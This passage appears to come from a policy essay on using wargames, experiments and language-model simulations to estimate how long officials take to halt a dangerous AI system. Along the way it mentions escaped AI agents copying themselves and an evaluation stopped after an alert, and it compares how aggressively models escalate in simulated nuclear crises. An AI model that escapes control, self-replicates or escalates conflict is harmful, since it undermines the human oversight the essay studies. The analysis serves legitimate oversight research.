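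In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels also advises sponsors that a broad question tends to produce areas for later analysis, while a focused one more often produces a specific hypothesis, which still has to be tested.

Parson takes a stricter view, and explicitly excluded predicting the future and testing hypotheses from the aims of his climate exercise. According to *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blogger's summary of a chapter by Parson, he considers complex simulation games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can replicate them under controlled conditions. He sees most of their value in prompting creative thinking, and he regards the critical discussion afterwards as essential because players can then challenge the scenario. A player who says in that discussion that their department would never have answered so quickly may provide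 better evidence about timing than the game did.

The Hoover Institution likewise holds that wargames don't predict what will happen in a crisis, though they can help explain why an outcome came about. It is building an open archive so that researchers can look for patterns across many games. The archive would help with the problem of small samples, but only if the organisers recorded how long decisions took.

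A designer writing in War on the Rocks recommends using games together with modelling and exercises, because each produces a different kind of evidence. For a halt, the model could be a timetable like the one in the first section. Games would help show which steps officials insist on finishing before they start the next, and drills and records of real incidents would supply the hours for each step.

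Perla and McGrady argue that games are valuable because players have to make choices and live with the consequences, which is closer to experience than to reading. One of their examples is President Clinton, who had read a novel about biological terrorism at about the time the White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. He called a special cabinet meeting that April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel may have influenced him more than the game did, and they admit that one of the psychology experiments they cite proves little. If they are right, though, an exercise might shorten a real halt by preparing the people who will have to order it, even if it measured nothing. An organiser who ran the same players twice would also be timing a more experienced group the second time.

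### The case for experiments

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues for experimental wargaming, in which researchers strip a game down to simple rules, vary one factor and run it dozens or hundreds of times. In his example, the factor is whether officials in a nuclear crisis have an AI adviser. Assigning the adviser to groups at random should spread cautious and reckless players evenly between the two conditions, so with enough groups, any large difference in behaviour must come from the adviser. Rautenbach argues that players who face consequences over several turns behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do. He doesn't report the results of such a study.

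Hogan and Brennen made this kind of comparison with language models as the players. Their software, Snow Globe, simulated a crisis between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both claimed the same province. Each leader got written instructions to be a "dove", who avoids war at all costs, or a "hawk", who will fight for the national interest. They ran each combination twenty times, and each game had a single move covering a year.

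| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

Only the instructions differed, and the increase from 1 to 14 is very unlikely to be luck. The increase from 1 to 4 is weaker evidence, because twenty runs are too few to detect a modest effect. If the two combinations were equally warlike, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in three.

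Experiments on this scale are also feasible with human players. Sixty two-hour sessions with twelve people each would take 1,440 player hours, about as many as RAND's first 52 sessions had taken by October 2025. RAND has run hundreds of sessions since, enough for an experiment that gives a randomly chosen half of the groups a written crisis threshold and compares how long the two halves take to decide.

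Parson's objection applies to any game that is more elaborate. The more a game resembles a real halt, with several teams, private talks and unplanned moves, the more ways two runs can differ besides the factor under study.

### Checking old exercises against what happened

His own climate game offers a rare chance to compare an exercise's imagined future with what happened. In the scenario for 2005, governments had signed a protocol at Kyoto in 1997 that set targets without providing the means to meet them, the United States had lost interest, and most rich countries had missed their earlier goals. That was a good description of what would hold up climate policy. He deserves little credit for the 1997 date, because a protocol was already due that year when he wrote, and several of his other dates were wrong. American interest collapsed in 1997 in the scenario, but the real government rejected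 the protocol in 2001. He had the European Union admit six new members in 2002, but it admitted ten in 2004. He also had governments preparing for their sixth climate conference in 2005, but they held the sixth in 2000 and the eleventh in 2005.

The 2020 scenario is more informative. To keep attention on the climate, Parson chose a fairly benign world without major wars, depressions or plagues. In reality, governments had scheduled a major climate conference in Glasgow for November 2020. The longest delay came from the COVID-19 pandemic, which postponed the conference by a year and was the kind of event Parson had deliberately left out.

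The designer chose these dates and never offered them as forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how well players judge time. But a hurricane or a government shutdown that no scenario includes could likewise delay a halt order.

People can rehearse the right disaster and still respond slowly. In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played through a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which struck the following year. Perla and McGrady judge that the game did not seem to help the agency respond effectively. They count the confusion of the federal response among the events that game designers cannot or do not want to imagine.

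Their example of success is the US Navy's series of games in the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. According to War Room (2026), Admiral Nimitz later said that the war held few surprises because so much of it had come up in the games. His remark is strong praise for the games as preparation, but it concerns what happened in the war, not how long anything took. Having won, he may also have remembered what the games got right better than what they got wrong.

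A wrong number in the scenario can also distort how quickly officials seem to decide. Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise in June 2001, simulated three weeks of crisis in two days. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of infection. If each person infected three others (an invented figure for comparison), there would be 27. Officials facing the faster outbreak have much less time before hospitals fill, so they look slower even if they decide just as quickly. The equivalent number in an AI exercise is how fast escaped agents copy themselves, which nobody has measured outside a few incidents.

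### Games that language models play

Language models make exercises quick and inexpensive to repeat. Hogan and Brennen simulated HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which players respond to an incident involving AI, in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card. They estimate that a small group of people would need twenty minutes or more. A researcher could run a thousand versions overnight.

None of those thousand runs would contain any deliberation time. The minute that Snow Globe takes is the time the computer needs to generate text, and a faster computer would shorten it. The time that passes in the scenario is even more arbitrary. After the players state their plans, the software prompts a model to write what happens "in the next month", and the user can replace "month" with "day". In HAIWIRE, one simulated player stands in for the whole group, so the players don't have to persuade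 each other.

The runs aren't independent either. They differ because the software randomises the model's output, but they all draw on the same training. A thousand runs are closer to asking one person the same question a thousand times than to asking a thousand people. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

Such games make it easy to vary the conditions. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. Newer models might also behave differently. Even so, the result gives designers of halt exercises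 a reason to vary the deadline deliberately, given how much already depends on an exercise's start date.

Payne argues that these simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In Wolfe's Arctic game, by contrast, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers played against a Russia run by ChatGPT, and experts judged ChatGPT more logical and measured than the real Kremlin. The prompt penalised escalation, which probably explains part of that result.

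Wolfe also reports that some of the attachés said the AI's quick replies kept them under constant pressure. A human team playing Russia would have needed time to argue, and the NATO side could have used that time to think. Replacing a human team with an AI may therefore speed up the other side's decisions, which would be a serious flaw in a game meant to time them.

A reasonable use for these simulations is to test a scenario before any officials see it. If the model orders a halt on the first move in 95 of 100 runs, the scenario is probably too obvious to be worth a Cabinet member's time.

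### A game on real time

To measure the time to halt, an exercise would have to run in real time. Players would work from their own offices for five days, with other work to do, and messages would arrive when they would in a real crisis, including at three in the morning. If a team needed a lawyer's opinion, someone would have to find the lawyer. A team playing China would keep Beijing hours, which are twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington's, so its ordinary working day would not overlap with that of a team in Washington.

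The organisers would decide in advance when the clock starts and stops. It could start when the first warning, hidden among routine reports, reaches anyone on the team, and stop when an engineer confirms that the system is off. Software would also record the steps in between, such as the first request for tests, the first draft of an order and the approval. If a team decided to leave the system running, its clock would keep running too, because the team would have made a decision without halting anything.

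The designers would still set some of the waiting time. If a team asks for an independent test of the model, the control room has to choose how long the answer takes. It could base these delays on the incidents of 2026 and report them separately, so that readers could see how much of the total time was due to the players.

The crisis would also need to feel urgent. In Parson's 2020 scenario, Europeans were panicking over a new Little Ice Age, but nothing got worse during play and no one had to act at once. The European teams concluded that they were rich enough to adapt and that there was no real crisis. Parson calls this a clear failure of design. A five-day exercise could easily fail in the same way if the fictional model did no further harm after Monday.

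Suppose ten teams play, and five of them, chosen at random, have a working hotline to the rival government. The exercise ends after 120 hours. All figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Hours until the halt took effect |
|---|---|
| Hotline | 9, 20, 41, 52, still undecided at 120 |
| No hotline | 26, 68, and three still undecided at 120 |

Six of the ten teams halted the system, after an average of 36 hours. That figure is far too low for all ten teams because it leaves out the slowest ones, and nobody can calculate the true average. It would be about 70 hours if the other four had all halted the moment the exercise ended, and about 310 hours if each had needed thirty days. If one of them would never have halted, there would be no average.

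With ten teams, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth finishing times, 52 and 68 hours, which makes 60 hours. The four unfinished times don't affect it, because all of them are longer than 120 hours. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use survival analysis to handle it. Applied to the game, it would record each unfinished team's time as "longer than 120 hours" instead of discarding it or guessing. It can also handle a team that drops out on the second day, provided the team didn't leave because it was stuck.

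Ten teams would still give only a rough answer. In about 98% of experiments like this one, the true median lies between the times of the second-quickest and second-slowest teams, which here are 20 hours and some unknown time beyond 120 hours.

The comparison between the groups is more promising. The median is 41 hours with a hotline and more than 120 without one, and four of the five quickest teams had the hotline. If the hotline made no difference, at least four of the quickest five would still have it by chance about one time in ten, so the result isn't convincing. If twenty teams showed the same pattern, with the hotline in eight of the quickest ten, the probability would be about one in 87.

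The comparison would also be less exposed to the biases in the earlier table. If playing a game halves everyone's time, 60 hours without a hotline becomes 30 and 30 hours with one becomes 15, so the hotline still halves the time. But if a real government also loses a fixed 20 hours getting people together, the true figures are 80 and 50 hours, so the hotline still saves 30 hours but no longer halves the time. An experiment could therefore show fairly well that a hotline helps, but less well how much.

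A week-long game would take a lot of player and staff time, though less than it might seem. If ten teams of eight people played two hours a day for five days, they would use 800 player hours, a little over half the total for RAND's first 52 sessions. Playing full-time would use 3,200. The control room would need staff through the night, and few serving officials could promise to be available for a whole week, which suggests that their availability would also slow a real decision.

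A last step would be to give some teams a disguised version of an incident whose real timing is known. For example, OpenAI began stopping its hacking evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. If teams of security staff given the same evidence in a game typically took two hours, the game would be running nearly three times too fast for that kind of decision. That correction factor would come from a single incident, and it would be a poor guide to how long a President would take to decide whether to stop a company's training run.
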